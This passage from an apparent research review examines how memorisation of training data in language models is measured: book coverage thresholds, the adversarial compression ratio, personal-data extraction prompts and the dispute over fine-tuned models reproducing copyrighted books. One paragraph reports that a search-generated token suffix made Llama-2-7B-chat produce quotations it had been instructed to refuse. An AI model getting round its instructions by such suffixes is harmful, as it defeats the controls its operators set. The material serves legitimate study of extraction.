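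The choice of book can make an even larger difference. In the 2025 study, the most probable original suffix in Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ under the same 70-billion-parameter model, 100,000 times the highest threshold in the table. With 10⁻¹⁶ as the threshold, coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* would be 55.6% instead of 68.5%. The other two books would also lose more coverage than the last column shows, because their thresholds in the table are below 10⁻¹⁶.

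The percentages are therefore only approximate measures of memorisation. The scores are exact, but the threshold between memorised and merely predictable text depends on which new book the author happened to write. The conclusion that the model memorised much of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct* is much more certain, since no plausible change of threshold would reverse it.

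### Memorised but out of reach

A suffix with a probability just above 10⁻²¹ can count as memorised, but nobody could obtain it by sampling from the model. A 95% chance of at least one exact copy would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The older term "extractable memorisation" blurs the difference between memorisation and extraction when the probabilities are this low. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage is extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

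1. Its score is above a threshold set by a matched comparison, which is the evidence that the model memorised it.
2. A fixed procedure produces it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the researcher chooses a realistic n and a small δ.

The second condition closely resembles the criterion that Hayes and colleagues applied to the Enron emails. That condition alone would also admit text that the model can easily guess or copy from the prompt. The first condition excludes such text, as long as the controls are just as easy to guess or copy.

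For illustration, they set n to 100,000 and δ to 5%. A suffix then needs a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵, or an average of about 81% per token. These are the results for *The Da Vinci Code* with the 70-billion-parameter model:

| | Exact copies | Copies with up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Above the matched threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |

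More than half of the novel therefore counts as memorised by this standard but is too improbable for ordinary sampling to produce in practice. The result is safest for the 12.3%, where the choice of control hardly matters because those suffixes are more than a hundred billion times as probable as the most probable original passage in Henry's novel.

In the bottom row, coverage is lower for near-copies than for exact copies, even though an exact copy also counts as having fewer than five edits. This can happen because the near-copy figures are minimum estimates from a form of beam search that Cooper and colleagues introduced in March 2026. The search can drop the true suffix partway through when its probability is very low, whereas the exact calculation always includes it.

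The same kind of search can retrieve text with less computation than random sampling. It keeps 20 partial continuations at each step and, at the last step, extends each one with each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows. This produces 800 candidate continuations for about as much computation as 20 samples. Among them, Cooper and colleagues found near-copies covering 17.1% of *The Da Vinci Code*, including 2.3% of the novel that sampling would not reach within 100,000 attempts. For this reason, their definition accepts any decoding procedure that needs a comparable amount of computation.

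A user would already need the book to pick out the right continuation among 800, or among 100,000 samples. Using only the single most probable continuation avoids this problem, and the near-copies produced this way covered 13.6% of the novel. All of these figures still assume that the user supplies 50 tokens of the real text for each suffix, so they describe fragments that someone with a copy of the novel could reproduce. The limit of 100,000 attempts also applies to each suffix separately. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) treats whether an output could replace the original on the market as a separate question.

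The difference between storing a text and being able to retrieve it may also matter in court. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) ask whether a model itself contains a "copy" of a work under US copyright law. If it does, distributing the model could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text. They expect US courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, as it is for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Llama 3.1 70B. They think this outcome is unsatisfying as policy.

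They find it much harder to classify works that take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract. If a model produces the true text once in 1,000 attempts, it is odd to say that the model contains that text without saying the same of the other 999 outputs. The argument is much stronger for a suffix that would take 10²¹ attempts. A court that followed this reasoning would probably give little weight to the 68.5% and more to the passages that a user can obtain in practice. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether models contain copies. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training images.

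### Authors who will write no new book

A book can't be paired with a newer one by the same author if the author has died or stopped writing. For Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, Cooper and colleagues suggest using new mysteries by other writers instead or, as an even looser match, a wide variety of new English prose.

A control that matches the test text less closely leaves more explanations open. Suppose a model gives a page of a Holmes story a higher probability than anything in a set of new thrillers. The model may have memorised the page, or it may have learned Conan Doyle's style so well that it would predict an undiscovered story of his nearly as easily. New Holmes stories by living writers would be a closer match, because they share the characters, the setting and some of the phrasing. But they are likely to quote the originals, so researchers would need to remove the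 quotations carefully.

To show how a general control might work, Cooper and colleagues applied the highest of their four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book. This lowered coverage of *The Hunger Games* from 53.3% to slightly below 46.4%, and that of *We Were Eight Years in Power* from 31.3% to above 28.4%. But four books are a small sample of English prose, and Henry's novel alone would have raised the threshold by five orders of magnitude. Adding more books could raise it further, and if one of them contained a list or a refrain that the model could continue almost perfectly, the threshold would be too high to detect much memorisation.

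A researcher with enough new books could avoid this by treating each whole book as one control. She would record the highest score in each of 499 books and use the fifth-highest of those scores as the threshold. Four unusual books could not spoil this threshold. By the ranking argument from the Wikipedia experiment, an unseen book of the same kind would have at most a 1% chance of containing any passage that scored above the threshold, so the test would again have a guaranteed false-positive rate, now for whole books. She would still have to check the highest-scoring passages in all 499 books for quotations.

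## Prompts that contain part of the answer: famous quotations and personal data

The studies of books in open models used the text just before each passage as the prompt. Other researchers make a special prompt for each text, either with a search program or by putting facts about a person into a template. Such a prompt can contain part of the text that the researcher then counts as memorised.

### The adversarial compression ratio

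Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a test that developers could not easily evade. If a developer instructs a chatbot never to recite a certain text, the chatbot will fail the usual completion test, although its weights have not changed. They therefore allow any prompt but limit its length. For a text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

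ACR(y) = tokens in y / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits y,

where the model has to produce y exactly under greedy decoding. They count y as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A 20-token quotation that an 8-token prompt can elicit has a ratio of 2.5.

The idea is that if the prompt is shorter than the text, the missing information must come from the model's weights. A "repeat after me" prompt fails this test because it contains the whole text plus an instruction, which makes it longer.

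Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a search program starts with a few random tokens and changes them step by step to make the text more probable. If it succeeds, it tries a shorter prompt, and if it fails, a longer one. The resulting prompts mostly look like gibberish. The program may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio can be higher than the measured one.

Pythia 1.4B had memorised 47% of a set of famous quotations by this standard, with an average ratio of 1.17. Some random Wikipedia sentences from its training data also met it. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would have a very high ratio, because a short request can produce them, and they exclude such text from their claims.

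### What the original controls could detect

The researchers ran two controls on Pythia models, using 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens and sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. The program never found a prompt shorter than the string or sentence it was meant to produce, and the researchers concluded that the method is "robust against false positives".

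The result for the random strings was almost inevitable. Each prompt has only one greedy continuation, and because Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. So at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, however good the model or the search program is.

The news sentences are a better control because a language model can predict much of ordinary English. But they are full of names and events, while famous quotations are usually general remarks in common words. The articles also appeared almost three years after the Pile, which Pythia was trained on. As with WikiMIA, they may be harder for the model to predict just because they are new.

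Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested a closer match, 100 famous quotations paraphrased by ChatGPT, and 11% of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1. They take the drop from 47% to 11% as a sign that the test measures memorisation of exact wording. However, if the paraphrases were not in the training data, 11% is also the false-positive rate, which conflicts with the paper's statement that "we never observe compression of non-training data". Some paraphrases may be near-duplicates of the originals or match versions already on the web, so the true rate could be lower.

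The paper's most striking results come from other models, on which neither control was run. In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat was instructed not to give famous quotations, and it refused requests for them. After the program added a couple of tokens to the request "Give me a famous quote", the model produced the target quotation anyway. The paper describes the quotation as compressed to those added tokens, without counting the fixed request, which already specifies the kind of text to produce.

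In another experiment, they fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of this further training, the model could no longer complete any of the answers, but many still had a ratio above 1. To find out how many answers would have a ratio above 1 without memorisation, they could have left a few invented authors out of the fine-tuning and tested the answers about those authors in the same way.

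### A basketball player's remark from 2026

In *First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tried the procedure on Llama 2 13B with remarks by two athletes. The ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" appears widely on the web. The basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff, that you may think about the worst that could happen, but then have to go and do something about it.

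| Text | Tokens in the text | Tokens in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

The Gretzky quotation and Brunson's remark both count as memorised, although the model cannot have memorised Brunson's remark. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained four words that he used, "allowed", "worst", "think" and "scenario", whereas the Gretzky prompt contained no words from the quotation.

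Cooper and colleagues had to relax the definition of success to get these results. The original program marks a prompt as successful when every token of the text is the model's first choice, given the correct tokens before it. In theory, greedy decoding must then produce the text. But the program stops as soon as it finds such a prompt, when a correct token may be only barely ahead of the next most likely one, and a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order. In 16 runs, Cooper and colleagues found 11 prompts that the program had marked as successful but that did not produce the exact text. They do not know whether this affected the results published in 2024.

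They instead accepted a prompt if the geometric mean probability of the text's tokens was at least 0.9. This guarantees a probability of at least about 17% for the whole Gretzky line and about 9% for Brunson's remark, but it does not guarantee that greedy decoding would produce either one, because a correct token could still rank second. The Brunson result therefore may not meet the original definition.

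The remark also passed by only one token, and one text cannot show how often unseen quotations pass. It does show that a ratio above 1 does not prove memorisation, at least under the relaxed condition. Llama 2 very probably did memorise Gretzky's line, and Cooper and colleagues do not conclude otherwise.

A more general reason to doubt the threshold of 1 is also that a prompt shorter than a sentence can hold enough information to specify it, even if the model has never seen the sentence. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen prompt of 22 tokens can carry up to 22 × log₂(32,000), or about 330 bits. If a model gives each token of an ordinary 23-token sentence a probability of one in eight, specifying the sentence takes only 69 bits, or 3 per token. Whether the program finds such a prompt depends on how good the search is and how the model responds to gibberish, so a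 better search program could produce more false positives.

### A penalty for reused words

Leakage is visible even in the example that opens the 2024 paper. The text is "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens, and the four-token prompt includes "TOBE". Cooper and colleagues suggest changing the ratio to

|y| / (|x*| + λo),

where |y| and |x*| are the lengths of the text and the prompt, o is the number of the text's tokens that the prompt reuses, and λ is the cost of each. With λ = 1, a single reused token would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/23, or exactly 1, and the remark would no longer count as memorised. Gretzky's ratio would stay at 1.21. If we count "TOBE" as two reused tokens, the ratio for Hamlet's line would fall from 3 to 2, and it would still pass. This seems right, because two words from the opening are a hint and the model still has to supply the rest.

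Cooper and colleagues offer the penalty as an observation and have not tested it. Anyone using it would have to choose λ and decide what counts as reuse. A strict comparison of tokens would probably treat "TOBE" as different from "To be", and a prompt could also reveal a word through a synonym or a translation.

A researcher could measure the effect of leakage without a penalty by testing quotations the model has not seen. They would run the program on a hundred recent remarks of similar length, using the same model and success condition, and see how high the ratios go. The search takes up to about ten hours per text, on one GPU for small models and four for larger ones. For a model the size of Llama 2 13B, all hundred searches would take at most about 4,000 GPU hours, a fiftieth of what it took to train the Hubble models.

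### Guessing an email address from a name

Prompts for personal data often contain part of the answer because the data follows a pattern. Many people's email addresses consist of their first and last names, so a prompt that asks for a named person's address may contain most of it.

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo on addresses from the Enron emails. When they gave it the text that came before an address in the training data, it predicted up to 8.8% of the addresses correctly, including some that followed no standard pattern. Given only the owner's name, it predicted very few, and most of those followed a standard pattern. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that most of the correct answers to two of its name-based prompts did not come from verbatim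 memorisation.

Huang, Shao and Chang also ran a control with the same number of Enron addresses from outside the training data. The results for the two sets differed when the prompt did not reveal the domain (the part after the @), and the researchers concluded that the models had recovered many of the addresses from their training data.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from a much larger study. They measure how much of the answer a prompt contains, which they call the cue:

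cue = longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of answer.

They ignore capital letters, spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, they compare only the digits. For email addresses, they calculate the cue separately for the parts before and after the @, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two, weighted by length.

An invented person, Maria Lindqvist, has a Gmail address made up of her full name. The prompt "name: Maria Lindqvist, email:" contains all 14 letters of the name, so the cue for the part before the @ is 1. The word "email" also contains four of the five letters of "gmail", so the overall cue is (14 + 4)/19, or about 0.95. If the part before the @ were "zk847", the overall cue would be 0.4, all of it from the word "email".

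They then count successes only among prompts whose cue is below a chosen limit, without rewriting the prompts to remove the cues. They call these successes cue-resistant memorisation.

### How far success falls

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages. The largest had 13 billion parameters. They took about 48,800 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number from mC4, in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and checked whether greedy decoding produced it. They also tested GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on the Enron emails.

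| Model and data | Correct answers | Success rate | Average cue, correct answers | Average cue, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B model, mC4 email addresses | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13B model, mC4 phone numbers | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| GPT-J, Enron email addresses | 333 | 0.95% | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On the mC4 data, the success rate for prompts with a cue below 0.5 was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number that differed by only one or two digits.

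A few correct answers had little overlap with their prompts. The 13-billion-parameter model produced a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with its prompt, and an English and a Swedish phone number with cues of 0.20 and 0.33. Unless these are placeholders, such as a row of consecutive digits, they are the most convincing cases of memorisation among the 645 correct answers.

Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other detail, worked even less often. With six such templates, translated from English into each of the other languages, the largest model reproduced 172 email addresses, a success rate of 0.06%. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, and on average the prompt contained 95% of the part before the @. Using the English templates for every language raised the number to 307, and most of the additional addresses were Gmail. Luo and colleagues suspect that the word "email"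 in the prompt made the model more likely to produce "gmail". The few phone numbers found this way were all Russian, and in every case the prompt included an email address containing the number.

### The same prompts for unseen people

The model may have memorised Maria Lindqvist's email address even though anyone could work it out from her name, so a high cue does not show that the model guessed. A limit on the cue excludes her address either way. To find out how often guessing succeeds, Luo and colleagues collected another 16,826 examples in the same languages, processed them in the same way and removed any email address that also appeared in the training data. At every limit on the cue, the success rates for seen and unseen examples were almost the same.

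This is stronger evidence than the cues alone, because the models did about as well on addresses they could not have memorised. The comparison could still miss a small amount of memorisation. If the rate for unseen addresses was also about 1%, sampling error could hide a difference of almost 0.2 percentage points, or about 90 of the 527 addresses.

Luo and colleagues ran no such control for GPT-J on Enron, where the cues for successes and failures were much closer together. The 2022 comparison with unseen Enron addresses suggests that memorisation plays a larger part there. Enron's employees often emailed each other, so many of their addresses must appear repeatedly in the collection.

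When Luo and colleagues asked for a list of phone numbers without naming anyone, the largest model produced 2,074 that they counted as real, about 0.28% of its output. They considered this negligible. Such a prompt cannot give away a particular person's number, but a model that has learned a country's number format will sometimes produce a real number by chance. Checking the output against a list of real numbers from outside the training data would show how often this happens.

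### Invented people in Hubble

Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies in Hubble's training data and found that repetition makes memorisation of personal data much easier to detect. Each biography gives a nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and a long random identification code.

The zero-copy biographies are useful controls here because some details are easy to guess. Wei and colleagues chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit each person's nationality. Even the standard models, which had seen none of the biographies, could often infer a nationality from a name.

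For email addresses, they asked the model to choose among 15 candidates. The wrong ones all shared many characters with the right one, so a cue from the name would have helped little. The largest model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly for 86% of the people whose biographies it had seen most often, while random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Overlap between prompt and answer cannot plausibly explain this result, so the sceptical conclusion about the mC4 models doesn't extend to personal data that a model has seen hundreds of times.

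Hubble also shows why shortening a prompt is a poor way to separate guessing from memory. Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens the whole biography up to the missing detail, and it was right almost every time when the training data contained 16 copies of that biography. It did much worse with only the name. The models could complete the identification code from the full preceding text but not from the name alone. Nobody could have guessed the code from either prompt, so the longer one helped the models recall what they had memorised. If a researcher removes context and the success rate falls, the lost successes may have been guesses or memories that the model could no longer retrieve.

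### Using the same procedure on unseen text

Researchers should build prompts for unseen texts with the same template or search program, time limit and definition of success as for the candidate texts. A search program needs the target text, so researchers must give it the unseen texts too. They should also measure how much each prompt overlaps with its target in both groups, using a method chosen in advance.

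With a template, the overlap is fixed before the model produces anything, so the researcher can also compare seen and unseen people whose prompts reveal the same amount of the answer. This comparison is riskier with a search program, because the search itself produces the overlap. The program may have put Brunson's words in the prompt because the model had not memorised the remark. Discarding every prompt with a high overlap would remove many of the false positives from the controls and make the method look safer than it is. The researcher should keep these prompts or apply the same penalty to both groups.

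Measures of the characters or tokens that a prompt shares with the answer also miss information that the prompt gives in other words, for example in a plot summary. Testing the model on unseen texts, with prompts made in the same way, would still reveal that kind of leak.

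## Plot summaries as prompts: the dispute over fine-tuned models and books

A plot summary can give away much of a passage without quoting it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, used plot summaries as prompts and reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce 85–90% of some copyrighted books. (Xinyue Liu, who led this study, is not the Liu behind the deletion experiments.)

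In September 2026, Cooper published a critique arguing that the measurement behind those figures is invalid. Actual and prospective plaintiffs in copyright cases had asked Cooper about the paper, which they hoped to cite as evidence. Cooper is also an author of the rival measures used in the studies of open models and chatbots, and so has a stake in the question. The critique is mostly about matches of only a few words, which make up most of the reported coverage. Cooper does not dispute the longest passages that the models produced.

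### From summary to passage

Liu and colleagues cut each book into passages of 300 to 500 words. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each passage in about half as many words, with instructions to mention the characters and keep the original order of the sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into full passages in the style of a named author. They tested the models on summaries of passages from a book they had left out of the fine-tuning, drawing 100 outputs for each summary.

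The researchers tested 30 books after fine-tuning on other works by each book's author, and another 51 books, by 32 authors, after fine-tuning only on the novels of Haruki Murakami. Testing each book with three models gave 243 results.

They call their measure book memorization coverage, or bmc@5, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book, ignoring punctuation.
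2. Remove from these runs any sequence of five or more words that also appears in the prompt.
3. Keep the remaining pieces that still have at least five words.
4. Pool the pieces from all outputs and calculate the share of the book's words that they cover.

Pooling the outputs makes it much more likely that a word is covered by chance. A book of 100,000 words has about 250 passages, so each model writes 25,000 outputs for it, or roughly ten million words. A word counts as covered if any one of these outputs matches it. Suppose a word has a 0.5% chance of a chance match in each of the 100 outputs for its passage. The probability of at least one match is then 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

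These are the most striking results:

| Book | Model | Coverage | Share of the book in runs of 50 or more words | Longest run in one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% | 394 words |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% | 462 words |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% | 445 words |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% | 467 words |

Average coverage was much lower, at 35.2% after fine-tuning on the same author and 48.5% after fine-tuning on Murakami. (The second group of books includes many bestsellers, so the difference does not show that Murakami's novels work better.)

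### What the paper's own controls rule out

To test whether the summaries were so detailed that any good model could rebuild the text from them, Liu and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o before fine-tuning. Its average coverage was 7.4%, and no run was longer than 26 words, so the summaries alone do not explain the high scores.

However, the unmodified model's style also rarely matches that of a novel. Where *Coraline* has "a very old house", GPT-4o wrote "a brooding mansion". A model fine-tuned to write like a novelist will use more of a novelist's ordinary phrases, even for a book outside its training data.

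Fine-tuning models on Murakami and testing them on other writers' books checks whether they had merely learned an author's style, or phrases from the author's other books. GPT-4o could hardly have learned Margaret Atwood's sentences from Murakami, yet its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* reached 72.3%. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen authors, or on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels, gave similar results.

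The models might also have improved simply by practising the task of expanding summaries. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned them on 5,736 machine-written stories, credited to an invented author, and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After synthetic stories | After Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 19.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 28.2% | 70.8% |
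| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 20.3% | 50.6% |

Practice at the task accounts for only part of the increase. But the paper's abstract describes the result for synthetic stories as "near-zero extraction", and Cooper objects that 19.4% can't count as near zero in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. The objection is fair, because some of the main results are about as low. GPT-4o's coverage of Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*, for example, was 19.6%.

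The description fits GPT-4o's long runs better, since its longest run from *The Handmaid's Tale* was still only 18 words after fine-tuning on the synthetic stories. Gemini and DeepSeek, though, produced runs of 64 and 90 words, long enough to suggest that they reproduced some memorised text even in this control. All three models had very probably been trained on Atwood's novel, so the experiment can't measure false positives.

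Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores after fine-tuning on Murakami and Woolf to overlap with the original training data. They think that fine-tuning a model on novels from that data makes it easier for the model to reproduce other books it has memorised. Cooper suggests that fine-tuning on literary prose may instead make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the wording of a real book. Fine-tuning on novels published after the training cutoff would help separate these explanations, because such novels are literary but absent from the original training data.

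### Matches of five to nine words

Five English words are about seven tokens, far fewer than the usual 50. Even with 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 completed nearly 2% of unseen Wikipedia passages with only one attempt at each. The measure used here requires fewer tokens and allows 100 attempts.

Cooper counts 24 of the 243 results in which coverage is between 20% and 51% although no single output contains a run of more than 20 words from the passage it was meant to reproduce. For Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o had a coverage of 43% and a longest run of 17 words. For John Grisham's *The Client*, the figures were 47% and 20 words. (These run lengths leave out text that a model reproduced from elsewhere in the book, so a few of the 24 may contain longer runs.)

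Ordinary writing contains many phrases of five words or more that other people have already used. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compares text that models write in response to everyday requests with text written by people. Its examples of text reproduced by Google's Gemini 1.5 models are fragments of about 50 characters, cut off mid-word. One is "one that stays with you long after you turn the f", which could come from almost any book review. Another describes liquid refrigerant passing through an expansion valve. Both would easily meet a five-word minimum.

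Human writing is a useful baseline for how often people repeat each other, but not for how often a model matches a particular book by chance. Models may use stock phrases more often than people do, and the people in such a comparison, unlike the models, do not write from a detailed summary of the passage. A model may therefore repeat more existing phrases than a person does without having memorised them.

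Cooper complained that the paper did not report how long its matches were. The version of November 2026, which does not cite the critique, now gives a breakdown. It assigns each covered word to the longest run that contains it:

| Longest run containing the word | Same author | Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 or more words | 1.7% | 5.6% |

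Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that the coverage does not come from short generic matches, but for most books the breakdown suggests that it does. Multiplying the share of coverage from runs of 50 or more words by the average coverage suggests that these runs cover roughly 2.7% of a typical book in the Murakami experiment and 0.6% in the other. These figures are minimum estimates of memorisation, since a model can also memorise shorter phrases, but they are far below the average coverage of 48.5% and 35.2%.

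*Coraline* is an exception. Three quarters of its covered words lie in runs of at least 50 words, which exceed the usual 50-token standard. Someone who rejected every shorter match would still conclude that GPT-4o could reproduce more than two thirds of the book in fragments.

### Words supplied by the summary

Cooper's second objection is prompt leakage. The trimming step removes only sequences of at least five words that appear in both the prompt and the output. Cooper gives the example of an invented sentence in imitation of Tolkien, "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh". A summary could mention Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh without using five of the sentence's words in a row. A good model might then write the exact sentence, and all eight words would count as memorised.

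The summaries supply a lot of this material. On average, they contain 57% of a passage's proper nouns and 20% of its words, not counting very short and very common ones. Cooper also found an instruction in the researchers' released code telling GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. The paper does not mention this instruction, and the Gemini and DeepSeek code did not appear to include it, which makes the comparison between models less well controlled.

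In the November version, Liu and colleagues tested whether more revealing summaries led to more extraction. For each of 73,170 combinations of a passage and a model, they found the longest run in any of the 100 outputs and compared it with four measures of how closely the summary resembled the passage. All the correlations were close to zero, and the highest was 0.08.

This is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long runs. It is weaker evidence about coverage, because the test records only the longest run for each passage, not the number of short ones. The same model also wrote all the summaries from the same instructions, so most of them probably leaked a similar amount. If every summary leaks enough to help with short phrases, comparing the summaries will not show it.

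Better evidence comes from passages that the models reproduced when given a summary of a different passage. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarised in the prompt. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. These passages were often similar in subject to the prompt, but more than a third of those analysed were over 50 passages away from the one summarised. A summary of one scene can't supply the exact wording of another that far away.

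Cooper accepts that reassembling a summary could not plausibly produce a verbatim run of 200 words. Results from Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, are further evidence that the text was in the model before fine-tuning. Before it was trained as a chat assistant, the model had coverage of up to 92% and produced a run of 2,680 words. Chat training cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

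The source of the memorised text is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues searched for the 50 longest runs from each book in two web collections totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. On average, 61% were missing, but the share fell to 26% when they ignored punctuation and capital letters. They treat the missing runs and the presence of 80 of the 81 books in pirated collections as circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete copies. One of their examples of a missing run, from Veronica Roth's *Divergent*, was on a web page whose formatting interrupted the text. The search therefore overstates how much was absent from the web.

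### The missing control

None of these experiments uses a book that could not have been in the models' training data. The closest to such a control is a "chance floor" in the November version, for which the researchers paired each of 30 books from their study with three unrelated ones. Average coverage was 0.9% between two unrelated books, but 11.1% between a book and the outputs that fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book.

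The 11.1% is higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though the unmodified model had summaries of the right book. Writing like a novelist evidently produces many accidental matches. The 11.1% probably understates the false-positive rate, because the prompts described different characters and events, so the summaries could not leak anything useful. For an unseen book, with summaries of its own passages, the rate could be slightly higher or several times as high.

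Some of the paper's other evidence is ambiguous for the same reason. Coverage rises with a book's popularity, as expected if models memorise widely copied books, but popular novels may also contain plainer and more predictable sentences. The three models cover largely the same books and words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, but three models given the same summaries would also tend to guess the same easy phrases.

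Books published after the model's training cutoff, which served as controls in the studies of open models, would test all of this at once. Several novelists in the Murakami experiment have written suitable ones. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so it cannot have trained on Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* or Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, all published in 2025. A researcher could have the same summariser describe these books, draw 100 outputs per passage from the same fine-tuned model, and apply the same trimming and matching. Any quotations from older works would have to be removed first, and the test would ideally cover ten or more books, because novels differ so much in how predictable they are.

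Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs for all 81 books cost about $11,500. That is roughly $140 per book, so ten controls would cost around $1,400 for this model.

Henry's *Beach Read* would be a useful comparison because GPT-4o's coverage of it was 38%, with no run longer than 17 words. If *Great Big Beautiful Life* and similar new novels also scored about 38%, the *Beach Read* score would be no evidence of memorisation, and Cooper would be right about the many books like it. If they scored about 12%, luck and leakage could not explain most of the 38%, and Liu and colleagues would have good grounds for counting short matches, at least when added up over a whole book. Cooper agrees that pooled short matches could be valid evidence if researchers calibrated them in this way.

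The highest scores would probably survive either result. Suppose *Sunrise on the Reaping* had a coverage of 40%, compared with 79% for *The Hunger Games*. Simply subtracting one from the other would understate memorisation, because some of the accidental matches would fall on words that the model had memorised anyway. If accidental matches are equally likely throughout the book, the estimate is

memorised share = (coverage − control coverage) / (1 − control coverage),

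or (0.79 − 0.40) / 0.60, which is 65%. The same control would reduce an average result of 48.5% to about 14%.

The experiment could also settle the argument about run length. The researcher would recalculate coverage with minimum runs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 words and find the length at which coverage of the new books falls close to zero. Only runs shorter than that would need the correction above.

### What the figures mean for a court

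Courts in two US lawsuits over books, against Anthropic and Meta, ruled that the training was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Liu and colleagues point out that neither court had evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the plaintiffs' books. They argue that users could now extract substantial portions "with little effort", and that the results could replace the originals on the market.

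The coverage figures are weak support for that claim, even if every match reflects memorisation. A coverage of 90% means that someone could assemble 90% of a book's words from thousands of outputs, not that a model wrote out 90% of the book. In those outputs, the book's words are mixed with invented text and often out of order. Cooper points out that a user would need the original book to write the summaries, pick out the correct fragments and arrange them, and estimates that this would cost far more than buying the book.

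Liu and colleagues also argue that the models' weights contain copies of the books, which could matter in countries where a company distributes a model but did not train it. The effort needed to extract the text is a weaker objection to this argument, though Lemley and Cooper's work suggests that US courts may still consider it. Neither of Cooper's objections affects the evidence of a plaintiff whose book appears in runs of several hundred words, but a plaintiff whose book has 40% coverage and no run above 20 words would need the missing control first.
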